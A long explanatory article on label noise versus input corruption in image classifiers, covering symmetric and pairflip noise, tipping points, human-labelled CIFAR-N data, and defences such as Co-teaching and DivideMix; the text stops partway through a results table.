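# Label noise and input corruption as separate robustness problems, and how far defences carry over from one to the other

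## Two ways a labelled image can be wrong

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "deer". Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from a large set of pictures, each with a recorded class, or label. Two kinds of fault in such data have each become a research field. Label noise means that some training pictures have the wrong label, though the pictures themselves are undamaged. Input corruption, such as blur, fog or graininess, degrades a picture without changing its correct class.

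If an annotator labels a clear photograph of a horse as a deer, the dataset has label noise. If the photographer takes the same picture in fog and the annotator labels it a horse, the image is corrupted but the label is correct. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (Scott, Luo and Ho, 2026) writes each example as a pair (x, y) of image and label, where image noise changes only x and a label flip changes only y. Older work on data mining calls these "attribute noise" and "class noise", a distinction that SCI2S's *Noisy Data in Data Mining* traces to a 2004 paper by Zhu and Wu. The phrase "noisy data" is best avoided, since some authors use it for wrong labels and others for grainy pictures.

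### How a classifier learns, and what it does with a wrong label

Many of the experiments on both faults use CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, divided evenly among ten classes that include horse and deer. Researchers train a network on one part of the dataset, the training set, and measure its accuracy on a separate test set of 10,000 images. For each image, the network computes ten raw scores. The softmax function turns these into predicted probabilities p(1), …, p(10), which are positive and sum to one. Training lowers the average cross-entropy loss over the training set. The loss for each image is −log p(y), where y is its recorded label.

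The formula uses the recorded label and no other information about the true class. Suppose the network gives our clear photograph a probability of 0.90 for horse and 0.02 for deer. The loss is about 0.1 if the label is "horse" and about 3.9 if it is "deer". The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class k is p(k) minus one if k is the recorded label, and p(k) otherwise. The correct label therefore raises the horse score with a gradient of size 0.10, while the wrong one raises the deer score with a gradient of size 0.98 and lowers the horse score with one of size 0.90. One mislabelled horse thus affects an update about as much as ten correctly labelled ones.

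A large network can fit wrong labels completely. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard networks on these images. One of the networks, Inception, reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would yield. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. This is called memorisation, which means the network fits individual training examples, including wrong labels, without learning a general pattern. The same networks also reached zero training error when the researchers kept the labels but replaced the images with random pixels, so they can memorise ruined images too.

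Networks usually memorise mislabelled examples late in training. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives two stages of training for a two-layer convolutional network on a simplified data distribution. In the first stage, the network fits all the correctly labelled examples and ignores the mislabelled ones, and what it learns generalises to new data. In the second, as the loss on the correctly labelled examples shrinks, the remaining gradient increasingly pushes the network to fit incidental details of the mislabelled ones, and test accuracy drops.

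Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measure memorisation with the memorised fraction, the share of wrongly labelled training examples for which the network's top prediction is the wrong label. They point out that its chance level is above zero. A network that confuses some horses with deer anyway will match some of the wrong labels by accident.

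Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, and several label-noise defences rely on this, but the order depends on the training method. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks fitted the wrong labels first when every update used the whole training set, both on arithmetic tasks and with a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Image classifiers normally train on small random batches, so the result does not overturn the usual pattern, but it does show that the pattern is an empirical one that a change of training method can break.

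### Where each fault enters the data

The probability of meeting an image x with label y factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

p(x) describes how likely each image is to appear, and p(y | x) describes how likely each label is for a given image. *AUGLOSS* (Otstot, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses this split to distinguish the two faults. Label noise changes p(y | x) in the training data, so the photographs are the same but some have the wrong class. Input corruption changes p(x), usually between training and use. For example, a network trained on clear photographs of horses may be given foggy ones, for which "horse" is still the correct label. A mislabelled photograph therefore keeps some of its value for training, because the network can still learn from it what images look like, as Peng and Jin (2025) observe in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*.

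Wrong labels also keep some information. Peng and Jin calculate that, when errors are spread evenly over the other classes, labels are useless only at an error rate of exactly (n − 1)/n for n classes, which is 90% for ten. Above that rate, a label is evidence against the class it names. Baygorrea and Gomes saw this on MNIST. After they replaced every training label with an incorrect one, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network had learned enough about the right answer to avoid it.

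*Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson, 2023) works out in general form what this split means for defences. Label noise is equivalent to changing the loss function, whereas a fault in the images also changes the set of classifiers available. Two small calculations show why.

Let T(ỹ | y) be the probability that an example of true class y gets the label ỹ. The expected loss on a noisy label is then

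Σ T(ỹ | y) · loss(prediction, ỹ), summed over ỹ,

which depends only on the prediction and the true class. It is an ordinary loss on clean data, though a different one from the loss we wanted. If annotators record 20% of horses as deer, cross-entropy on clear horse photographs becomes −0.8 log p(horse) − 0.2 log p(deer), and its minimum lies at p(horse) = 0.8 and p(deer) = 0.2. "Horse" still wins. So with unlimited data this much noise would only make the network less confident, and much of the damage to accuracy in practice comes from memorising a finite sample.

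Let c(x) be the foggy version of scene x. A classifier f that receives foggy pictures computes f(c(x)). If the fog has removed the detail that separates two scenes, no choice of f can recover it, so adjusting the loss cannot help. This gives some theoretical reason to expect a defence that works only through the loss to do less for degraded images than for wrong labels. I would not rely on this heavily, because Iacovissi and colleagues assume a known corruption process and compare the best achievable risks, and a trained network may be far from the best achievable in either case.

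In real data, the two factors also don't always change separately. In thick enough fog, a person may be unsure whether an animal is a horse or a deer, so p(y | x) changes along with p(x). People also mislabel such pictures more often, so input corruption can cause label noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses this link to generate realistic wrong labels.

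### Two protocols, and the cells between them

To test robustness to label noise, researchers take a dataset with good labels, change the class of a chosen share of the training examples, train on the result, and measure accuracy on the untouched test set. The share of wrong labels is the noise rate. The new class may be any other class with equal chance (symmetric noise) or a fixed other class for each original class (pairflip noise).

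The harm from wrong labels depends a good deal on the amount of data. When half the training labels were wrong, the accuracy of Peng and Jin's network fell from 95.30% to 85.35% on CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, another network's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.8%. Peng and Jin attribute the small gain to their design, which lengthened training so that each network saw the same amount of correctly labelled data. They also introduced the errors dynamically. If that means they drew new errors on every pass, the network had no fixed wrong labels to memorise, which would make their test milder than the usual one.

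To study input corruption, researchers do the reverse, training on clean images and testing on degraded ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set this pattern in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of degradation to ImageNet's validation images. They ask researchers not to train on those degradations, because the benchmark is meant to show how a network handles conditions it has not seen.

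Both faults differ from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly in a way computed to make a particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over degradations that don't depend on the classifier, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change.

The two standard protocols differ in both the kind of fault and the stage at which it occurs. If a label-noise defence fails on foggy test images, the reason may be that fog is unlike a wrong label, or that the defence acted only on faults present during training. Varying the fault and the stage independently separates these explanations.

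| | Fault in the training data | Fault at test time |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong label** | The standard label-noise protocol | An error in the measurement |
| **Degraded image** | Rarely tested as a fault | The standard corruption protocol |

Researchers have neglected the case where training images are degraded but their labels are correct. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) studied it on CIFAR-10 by adding pixel noise or blur to between 0% and 100% of the training images and testing on clean and degraded images. *A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality* (2025) did something similar with AI-generated images. Many researchers train on altered images as a defence (data augmentation), but they seldom ask what happens when the training images were bad to begin with.

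Data mining researchers have been more thorough here. SCI2S, a research group at the University of Granada, distributes datasets with attribute noise in the training part only, in the test part only, and in both, at levels from 5% to 20%. Its datasets with class noise have noisy labels only in the training part.

Experiments that combine cells are also rare. In 2022, Otstot and colleagues described training on noisy labels and then testing on corrupted images as a novel task.

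### Why a wrong test label is a different kind of problem

The table lists wrong labels at test time as a measurement error. Suppose the classifier correctly answers "horse" for the clear photograph, but the test set labels it a deer. The scorer counts the answer as wrong. Correcting the label would not change the classifier, and its users would notice no difference. A defence cannot make a network robust to this error, because the error is in the test set.

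Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious test labels and showed each flagged image to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this measure, 0.54% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5.83% of the ImageNet validation set were mislabelled. Both figures are lower bounds, since nobody checked the images the algorithm didn't flag. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, checked the ImageNet validation set far more exhaustively and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, so a classifier that always named the right object would be marked wrong on roughly one image in eight.

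Mislabelled test images distort measured error more as classifiers improve, because stronger models make fewer real mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, on a benchmark drawn partly from ImageNet, 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled.

Label errors in a test set can also favour the wrong model. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced the systematic mistakes in the test labels more often than smaller ones. At the error rates present in the test sets, correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models. But on ImageNet with corrected labels, the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled test images rose by 6%. A plausible reason is that the same annotation process produced the training and test labels, so a network that has learned the annotators'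 habits scores higher. A label-noise defence that worked perfectly would lose that advantage, so evaluating it requires a test set with clean labels.

Corruption benchmarks have the same label errors as the test sets they are built from. ImageNet-C, for example, reuses the ImageNet validation images and their labels. On CIFAR-10, the errors that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed can shift overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Any errors their algorithm missed would add to that, but comparisons on CIFAR-10 are probably still safer than on ImageNet.

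### Does a defence carry over?

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey, remarked that researchers had treated noisy labels and noisy inputs as separate fields, even though work on both aims to learn representations that withstand noisy data. In 2022, Otstot and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how defences against shifted images behaved when the training labels were wrong.

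Training that discourages a network from relying on incidental details of individual images might help with both wrong labels and corrupted images. The network uses those details to memorise wrong labels, and they are often the first thing that blur destroys.

There is also reason to expect interference, because an unusual image with a correct label can have as high a loss as a mislabelled one. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (Wang, Liu and Plummer, 2025) gives the example of two images labelled "dog". One is a real dog in an unfamiliar visual style, with a loss of 0.67, and the other is a mislabelled picture, with a loss of 0.65. A defence that discards high-loss examples as probably mislabelled would discard the real dog first. The paper's experiments concern changes of visual domain, such as from photographs to sketches. Whether fog and blur in the training set have the same effect is an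 empirical question, as is whether a defence built for one of these faults helps with the other, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse.

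## How symmetric and pairflip label noise are made

In the standard label-noise test, researchers add errors on purpose, so they know which labels are wrong. However, these errors follow an artificial rule, and two rules with the same noise rate can harm a model to very different degrees.

### From a clean dataset to a noisy one

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. To add label noise, a researcher picks a noise rate r and a transition matrix with one row for each true class and one column for each recorded label. For each training image, the researcher draws a recorded label at random using the probabilities in the row for the image's true class. The new labels normally stay fixed throughout training.

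Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, a paper on a defence that trains two networks together, write out the two standard matrices. For K classes, symmetric noise has this one:

```
1-r       r/(K-1)   r/(K-1)   ...   r/(K-1)
r/(K-1)   1-r       r/(K-1)   ...   r/(K-1)
...
r/(K-1)   r/(K-1)   r/(K-1)   ...   1-r
```

Pairflip noise has this one:

```
1-r   r     0     ...   0
0     1-r   r     ...   0
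...
r     0     0     ...   1-r
```

Under pairflip, each class loses labels only to the next class on the list, and the last class loses them to the first. CIFAR-10 lists its classes alphabetically (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), so mislabelled horses become ships. The 5,000 horses end up, on average, with these labels:

| Recorded label | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 50% | Pairflip, 45% |
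|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 4,000 | 2,500 | 2,750 |
| Ship | 111 | 278 | 2,250 |
| Each of the other eight classes | 111 | 278 | 0 |

At 50% symmetric noise, the true class keeps 50% of the labels and each wrong class gets about 5.6%. At 45% pairflip, the true class keeps 55% and a single wrong class gets the other 45%. Both rules leave every label with about 5,000 images. Under symmetric noise, half the images labelled "horse" are horses and the rest are spread about evenly over the other classes. Under pairflip, 2,750 are horses and 2,250 are frogs.

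Pairflip noise concentrates each class's errors on a single wrong label, whether or not that label is plausible. Han and colleagues present it as a simulation of annotators who confuse very similar classes, but the cyclic rule does this poorly on CIFAR-10. It relabels some deer as dogs, some horses as ships and some trucks as airplanes. Deer and dogs are both four-legged animals, but few people would make the other two mistakes.

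### When the wrong label wins

Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, work out how much label noise the best possible classifier can tolerate. With unlimited data, that classifier learns how often each label occurs with each kind of image and predicts the most frequent one. For an image that clearly belongs to one class, the prediction is therefore correct as long as the diagonal entry is the largest in its row.

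Under symmetric noise, the correct label remains the most common one in each class if 1 − r > r/(K − 1), or r < (K − 1)/K, where r is the noise rate and K is the number of classes. This limit, which Oyen and colleagues call the tipping point, is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For pairflip, the condition is 1 − r > r, so the tipping point is 50% for any number of classes. In general, if the errors of each class fall evenly on s wrong classes, the tipping point is s/(s + 1).

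This explains the rates that Han and colleagues chose, which later papers often repeat. With ten classes, the true label leads each wrong one by 44 percentage points at 50% symmetric noise, but by only 10 at 45% pairflip. *Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels* (2021) restricts its experiments to symmetric rates below (K − 1)/K and pairflip rates below 0.5.

The labels also carry different amounts of information at the two limits. At 90% symmetric noise on ten classes, a label is useless, as Peng and Jin calculated. At 50% pairflip, the label "horse" still narrows the image down to a horse or a frog, but the data don't show which. Above 50%, a network learns the wrong class for almost everything, and a person who knew the direction of the flips could correct it by renaming the outputs. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) could study flips at a rate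 of 0.7 because its method also used a small set of labels known to be correct.

Oyen and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, drawing each class's wrong labels from the one, two or five classes that an automatic measure rated most similar to it. The table gives test accuracy for networks trained with CleanLab, which removes suspect examples before training.

| Wrong classes per true class | Tipping point | Accuracy at 40% noise | At 60% | At 80% |
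|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83.4% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 50.7% |

The collapse happens roughly where the theory predicts. Networks trained without any defence declined steadily instead. When all the mislabelled examples of a class had the same wrong label, these networks' accuracy fell from 78% at 20% noise to 59% at 40%, 35% at 60% and 15% at 80%. The theory leaves out memorisation, which lowers a real network's accuracy well before the tipping point.

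Memorisation can also hide the difference between the two kinds of noise. In Han and colleagues' experiments, an undefended network scored 48.9% on CIFAR-10 after training with 50% symmetric noise and 49.5% with 45% pairflip, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. A network that reproduces the noise it has memorised will be right about as often as its training labels were, whichever kind of noise they contain. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) reports 75.5% and 63.3% for undefended training in the same two conditions, a gap of 12 points. It used a different network and held back a tenth of the noisy data for validation, which may have limited memorisation. Accuracy figures for "CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise" are therefore comparable within a paper but often not between papers.

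### Ambiguous images and clustered errors

The tipping points above hold for images that clearly belong to one class. An image that could be either of two classes is more fragile under pairflip. Suppose a blurry animal is a deer with probability p and a dog with probability 1 − p, and that a share r of deer become dogs while a share r of dogs become frogs. The recorded label is "deer" with probability (1 − r)p and "dog" with probability (1 − r)(1 − p) + rp. "Deer" wins only if

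p > (1 − r)/(2 − 3r).

Without noise, the threshold is 0.5. Pairflip noise raises it to 0.57 at a 20% rate and to 0.85 at 45%. At 45%, even a perfect learner would call an animal a dog when it was 80% likely to be a deer. Symmetric noise doesn't move the threshold, because it shrinks the gaps between class probabilities by the same factor. Swapping two classes at equal rates doesn't move it either, as long as the rate is below 50%. One-way flips between similar classes are therefore the harmful case, because many images are ambiguous between those classes.

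Errors can also cluster on particular images within a class. Suppose annotators mislabel 500 of 5,000 horses, and all 500 are among the 700 white horses. The noise rate is 10% for the class but 71% for white horses, so a network will learn to label white horses as something else. The tipping point therefore applies to the noise rate among similar images rather than the overall rate.

Oyen and colleagues compared several such patterns on artificial data with two features per example. The most harmful pattern changes the labels of examples whose true class is most certain, far from the real boundary between classes, to their most plausible wrong class. This creates a false boundary in a region the network would otherwise have classified easily, and it significantly lowered accuracy at noise rates of just 10% and 20%.

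The effect was much weaker on real images. Oyen and colleagues approximated the same pattern on CIFAR-10, using visual similarity to choose which images' labels to flip. At noise rates of 20% and 40%, an undefended network scored between one point higher and three points lower than with class-dependent noise of the same spread. Their similarity measure may have selected the wrong images, or the effect may depend on data simple enough to have neat regions.

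*Early Stopping* describes another common way to make instance-dependent noise. It gives each image its own flip rate, drawn from a normal distribution around the intended average with a standard deviation of 0.1. It then multiplies the image by random weights belonging to its true class and converts the results into probabilities for the wrong classes. Images with similar pixels tend to get similar wrong labels, but the method does not target images that people find hard. At a 20% noise rate, undefended networks scored 85.1% with this noise and 84.0% with symmetric noise, so this noise was no harder for them.

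### The same name for different noise

A stated noise rate isn't always the share of wrong labels. In the matrix above, a flipped label always moves to a different class, but some papers draw the new label from all K classes, so the correct one can come up again. *NLNL* (2019) uses both versions in different experiments, calling them "symm-exc" (true label excluded) and "symm-inc" (true label included). *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) uses the inclusive version.

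Under the inclusive version, a stated strength of s produces a noise rate of s(K − 1)/K. A strength of 0.4 gives 36% wrong labels with ten classes and 39.6% with 100, so the distinction matters mainly when there are few classes. It also matters more at high noise. At a stated 80% on CIFAR-10, the true class keeps 20% of the labels under the exclusive version and each wrong class gets 8.9%. Under the inclusive version the figures are 28% and 8%, which is noticeably easier.

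*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) also uses the inclusive version. At a "corruption strength" of 1, every class is equally likely, so a tenth of CIFAR-10 labels stay correct. The paper also uses "corruption strengths" for the severity of damage to test images, so readers have to check whether a given strength refers to labels or images.

"Asymmetric" noise is even less standardised. On CIFAR-10 it often means a fixed list of plausible mistakes from a 2017 paper by Patrini and colleagues. Trucks become automobiles, birds become airplanes, deer become horses, and cats and dogs swap. *NLNL* and *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) both use this list. On CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five, the usual rule moves labels only within a group.

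The list covers only five of the ten classes. In *Data Ambiguation*, a rate of 0.4 is the probability that an image from a listed class flips. That makes 2,000 labels wrong in each of the five classes, or 10,000 in total, so "40% asymmetric noise" means that 20% of the whole training set is mislabelled. It also leaves the classes unequal in size, with 7,000 images labelled "horse", of which 2,000 are deer, and 3,000 labelled "deer", all correctly. Cyclic pairflip at 40% makes 20,000 labels wrong but keeps the classes equal in size.

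Other papers call the cyclic rule "asymmetric", including *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (2026), which applies it to a toy dataset of ten spirals. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) separates "asymmetric-next", where each class flips to the next, from "asymmetric-pair", where classes form couples and swap labels. By the threshold calculation above, the cyclic rule moves the boundary between two similar classes but swapping does not, so the choice can affect results even when the noise rates match.

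### Labels from human annotators

Wei and colleagues collected real mistakes to compare with the synthetic ones. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers for each image. The result, CIFAR-10N, has five sets of labels:

| Label set | How each label is chosen | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Majority vote, with a random pick if all three differ | 9.03% |
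| Random 1, 2 and 3 | The first, second or third worker's answer | 17.23%, 18.12%, 17.64% |
| Worst | A wrong answer if any worker gave one | 40.21% |

The "Worst" set combines the mistakes of three people into one set of labels, so it doesn't represent any real group of annotators. It can help show whether errors cluster, though. If each worker had erred independently on about 17.7% of images, 44% of images would have at least one wrong answer. The actual figure is 40%, so some images were evidently harder than others. The workers agreed unanimously on 60.27% of images, but all three were right on only 59.79%. On the 240 or so images that make up the difference, three people independently chose the same "wrong" class, and some of those may be mistakes in the official labels.

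The human errors combine features of both synthetic rules, since each class is mislabelled mostly as one or a few similar classes and occasionally as any of the others. Workers confused trucks and automobiles about 25% to 30% of the time, and they mostly mistook animals for other animals. They also preferred "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer", which matches the directions in the fixed list of Patrini and colleagues. The list therefore imitates human errors better than the cyclic rule does, although it leaves out the occasional errors spread across the other classes.

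In CIFAR-100N, each CIFAR-100 training image has a label from one worker, who first chose a group and then a class within it. The noise rate was 40.20% for classes and 25.60% for groups, so well over half of the wrong labels were outside the correct group. The usual synthetic rule for CIFAR-100 never produces such errors. For a few classes, including pine tree, shrew and streetcar, the most common label was wrong, which puts those classes past their tipping point even though the overall rate is 40%. Some of the "errors" are defensible. For pictures of a man holding a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but many workers chose "man".

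To isolate what the transition matrix misses, Wei and colleagues measured the matrix for the human labels and generated synthetic noise from it. The two sets of labels had the same noise rate and the same confusions between classes, and differed only in which images were mislabelled. A network trained without a defence reached 77.7% on the CIFAR-10 test set with the "Worst" human labels, and scored 9 points higher with the synthetic equivalent. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images, and they found that networks memorised the human errors more readily. On CIFAR-100 the gap was only 1.2 points.

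Defences narrowed the gap between human and synthetic noise, and a few reversed it, so an undefended network exaggerates how much the two differ for a defended one. A difference remains on CIFAR-100, however. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, report that their earlier method NegScale reaches 77.8% with 40% pairflip and 80.4% with 40% instance-dependent noise, but 66.3% on CIFAR-100N, where 40% of the labels are also wrong. The choice of images mattered little in Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison, so the likelier cause is the pattern of confusions between classes, which the standard synthetic rules don't reproduce. On CIFAR-10, NegScale scores above 95% on every synthetic test, including 80% symmetric noise, and 93.5% on the "Worst" labels, so that benchmark leaves little room to tell good defences apart.

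Real datasets are also less noisy than the hardest synthetic tests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection*, cite reported noise rates between 8.0% and 38.5%. A defence that fails a 45% pairflip test, which is near the theoretical limit, may still work well on labels that people produce.

Several researchers have tried to generate more realistic errors without paying annotators. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* does this by degrading images. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) trains a reference classifier, counts which classes it confuses, and flips labels with probabilities proportional to the exponential of those confusion values. If the values are proportions between 0 and 1, the noise is close to symmetric because the exponentials are nearly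 equal, but with raw counts almost all of a class's errors go to a single wrong class.

### Confusable pairs in text classification

The difference between scattered and concentrated errors also applies to text. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested it on Laya, a classifier that reads a message, such as a customer-support ticket, and chooses one of several named answers. They trained it on 2,818 examples and tested it on 1,065 others with unaltered labels. In some runs they replaced labels with random wrong answers, and in others they replaced each label with a fixed partner, the wrong answer that models trained on clean labels rated most probable.

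Laya's accuracy was 86.9% with clean labels. Symmetric noise at 20% lowered it by 3.4 points, and confusable-pair noise at 20% lowered it by 7.4, though both changed exactly 548 labels. The confusable-pair loss was close to the 8.7 points lost with 40% symmetric noise. A simpler classifier based on word and character counts also lost less with 20% symmetric noise (6.9 points) than with 20% confusable-pair noise (10.1 points). At 40%, it lost 19.5 and 35.1 points, so the gap widened as the noise approached the 50% tipping point.

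Each noisy Laya result comes from a single training run, and a language model wrote all the examples and labels. Khan and Misri also chose the partners using the test examples, which they say may have made confusable-pair noise look somewhat worse than it is. Both 20% losses are nonetheless too large to be explained by chance differences on the test set.

Khan and Misri's experiment doesn't show why confusable pairs are worse. The cause could be that the errors for each answer all give the same wrong answer, or that this wrong answer is plausible. They didn't run the control that would separate these causes, in which each answer has a fixed partner chosen at random. Cyclic pairflip on CIFAR-10 is close to that control because it pairs classes in alphabetical order, mostly regardless of how they look. To measure the harm from plausible mistakes, researchers would need the fixed list of confusable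 pairs or human labels instead.

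## What label-noise defences rely on

Every defence against label noise assumes something about how wrong labels differ from correct ones, so the distribution of errors in a dataset affects how well the defences work as well as how much damage the errors do. Some defences leave out examples whose labels look wrong, or keep the images and replace the labels. Others train on every label but change the loss function so that wrong labels influence the network less.

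### Co-teaching

Small-loss selection means training only on examples with low loss, on the assumption that these have correct labels. It depends on networks usually learning correctly labelled examples before they memorise wrong labels. Until a network memorises a wrong label, its loss on that example stays high, so the example can be identified as mislabelled.

Han and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, Co-teaching. It trains two networks of the same design that start from different random weights. For each batch of 128 images:

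1. Each network computes its loss on every image.
2. Each network picks the share R of the batch on which its loss is lowest.
3. Each network updates its weights using only the images that the other network picked.

The share R shrinks as training proceeds. After T passes through the data, or epochs, it is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1),

where τ equals the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assume is known. With 45% pairflip noise, each network keeps 95.5% of the batch after one epoch, 77.5% after five and 55% from the tenth onwards. That last figure is about 70 images out of 128, the number that should have correct labels. The discard rate can start low because networks memorise little in the early epochs. It must rise before memorisation starts to lower the loss on the mislabelled images too.

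Co-teaching trains two networks, each on the low-loss examples the other selects. If a network trained on its own selections, its loss on any mislabelled image it picked would fall, making it more likely to pick that image again. Two networks with different starting weights make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pairflip noise, Co-teaching reached 72.6% test accuracy, while MentorNet, which selected examples with a single network in the version tested, reached 58.1%. With 50% symmetric noise, the gap was only about three points, 74.0% against 71.1%.

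Accuracy depends a good deal on τ, the noise-rate setting that determines how many examples are discarded. Han and colleagues varied τ on MNIST with 45% pairflip noise. Accuracy was 77.9% when τ was 0.75 times the noise rate, 87.6% when the two were equal, 97.9% at 1.25 times and 69.5% at 1.5 times. Up to a point, discarding too much seems better than discarding too little, probably because the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap.

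### DivideMix

At 45% label noise, Co-teaching ends up ignoring nearly half of the training images, even though images with wrong labels are still usable. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) drops the suspect labels and keeps the images.

On CIFAR-10, DivideMix first trains two networks on all the data for ten epochs. At the start of each later epoch, it computes each network's loss on every training example and fits a mixture of two Gaussians to that network's losses. Each example receives a probability w of belonging to the Gaussian with the lower mean, which represents correct labels. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled images. As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the other's division of the data.

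The two groups then get different training targets. For a labelled image, the target is w times the recorded label plus (1 − w) times the network's own prediction, so a doubtful label gets less weight. For an unlabelled image, it is the average prediction of both networks. DivideMix sharpens these targets by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. An average prediction of 0.8 for horse and 0.2 for deer becomes 0.94 and 0.06. Finally, DivideMix blends random pairs of images and their targets, and trains on the blends.

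DivideMix doesn't need a discard rate set in advance because its mixture finds the split from the losses. But this can fail under asymmetric noise. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary training during the first ten epochs fitted the wrong labels so confidently that most losses were close to zero, leaving the mixture little to separate. Li and colleagues solved this by penalising confident predictions in those epochs. Blending the recorded label with the network's prediction also helped most under asymmetric noise. Without it, best-epoch accuracy fell by 5.7 points under 40% asymmetric noise and by 0.1 under 20% symmetric noise.

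With both safeguards, DivideMix reached 93.4% accuracy at its best epoch under 40% asymmetric noise, compared with 85.0% for an undefended network. Under 50% symmetric noise, the figures were 94.6% and 79.4%. This symmetric noise can redraw the true class, which makes it easier at high rates. At a stated rate of 80%, DivideMix scored 93.2% with this noise and 79.8% with noise that always changes the label.

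### When low loss stops marking correct labels

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out when the assumption behind these methods holds. They show that a network that minimises the expected cross-entropy on the noisy labels gives correct labels a lower loss than wrong ones if every diagonal entry of the transition matrix is the largest in both its row and its column. The guarantee covers only comparisons between examples with the same recorded label.

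For a clear image, this ideal network predicts the proportions in the matrix row of the image's true class, so the losses follow directly from the matrix. For images labelled "horse" they are:

| Image | 50% symmetric | 45% pairflip |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, correctly labelled | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Frog labelled "horse" | 2.89 | 0.80 |

A real network only approximates the ideal one, which minimises expected loss on the noisy labels. Gui and colleagues show that, among examples given the same label, the correctly labelled ones still have lower loss if the error in each predicted probability is small enough. It must be less than half the difference between the chance that an example of that class keeps its label and the highest chance that an example of another class receives it. With ten classes, this limit is 0.22 under 50% symmetric noise but only 0.05 under 45% pairflip, which helps explain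 why pairflip is the harder test for small-loss selection.

Losses for different recorded labels may not be comparable. When CIFAR-10 is corrupted using the fixed list of plausible mistakes, 40% of the images in five classes get a wrong label and the other five classes are untouched. The ideal network's loss is then 0 for a horse, 0.51 for a correctly labelled deer and 0.92 for a deer labelled "horse". Co-teaching with τ set to the stated 40% would discard 20,000 images, of which only 10,000 have wrong labels. The other 10,000 would come from the 15,000 correctly labelled images in the five affected classes, which have the next-highest losses, so two thirds of the good examples of deer, cats, dogs, birds and trucks would be discarded. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend ranking examples separately within each recorded class, using the average loss over several epochs.

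Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, found a much more severe failure of this kind with frozen vision models. These are large pre-trained networks whose weights stay fixed while a small classifier learns from their outputs. Li and Wang's main dataset, ISIC2019, has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes, the largest about 54 times the size of the smallest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. At a 40% noise rate, with the vision model DINOv2, the averages over five runs were:

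| Method | Symmetric noise | Asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no defence | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Co-teaching | 50.5% | 35.1% |
| DivideMix | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| ELR | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Agreement cascade | 51.9% | 56.7% |

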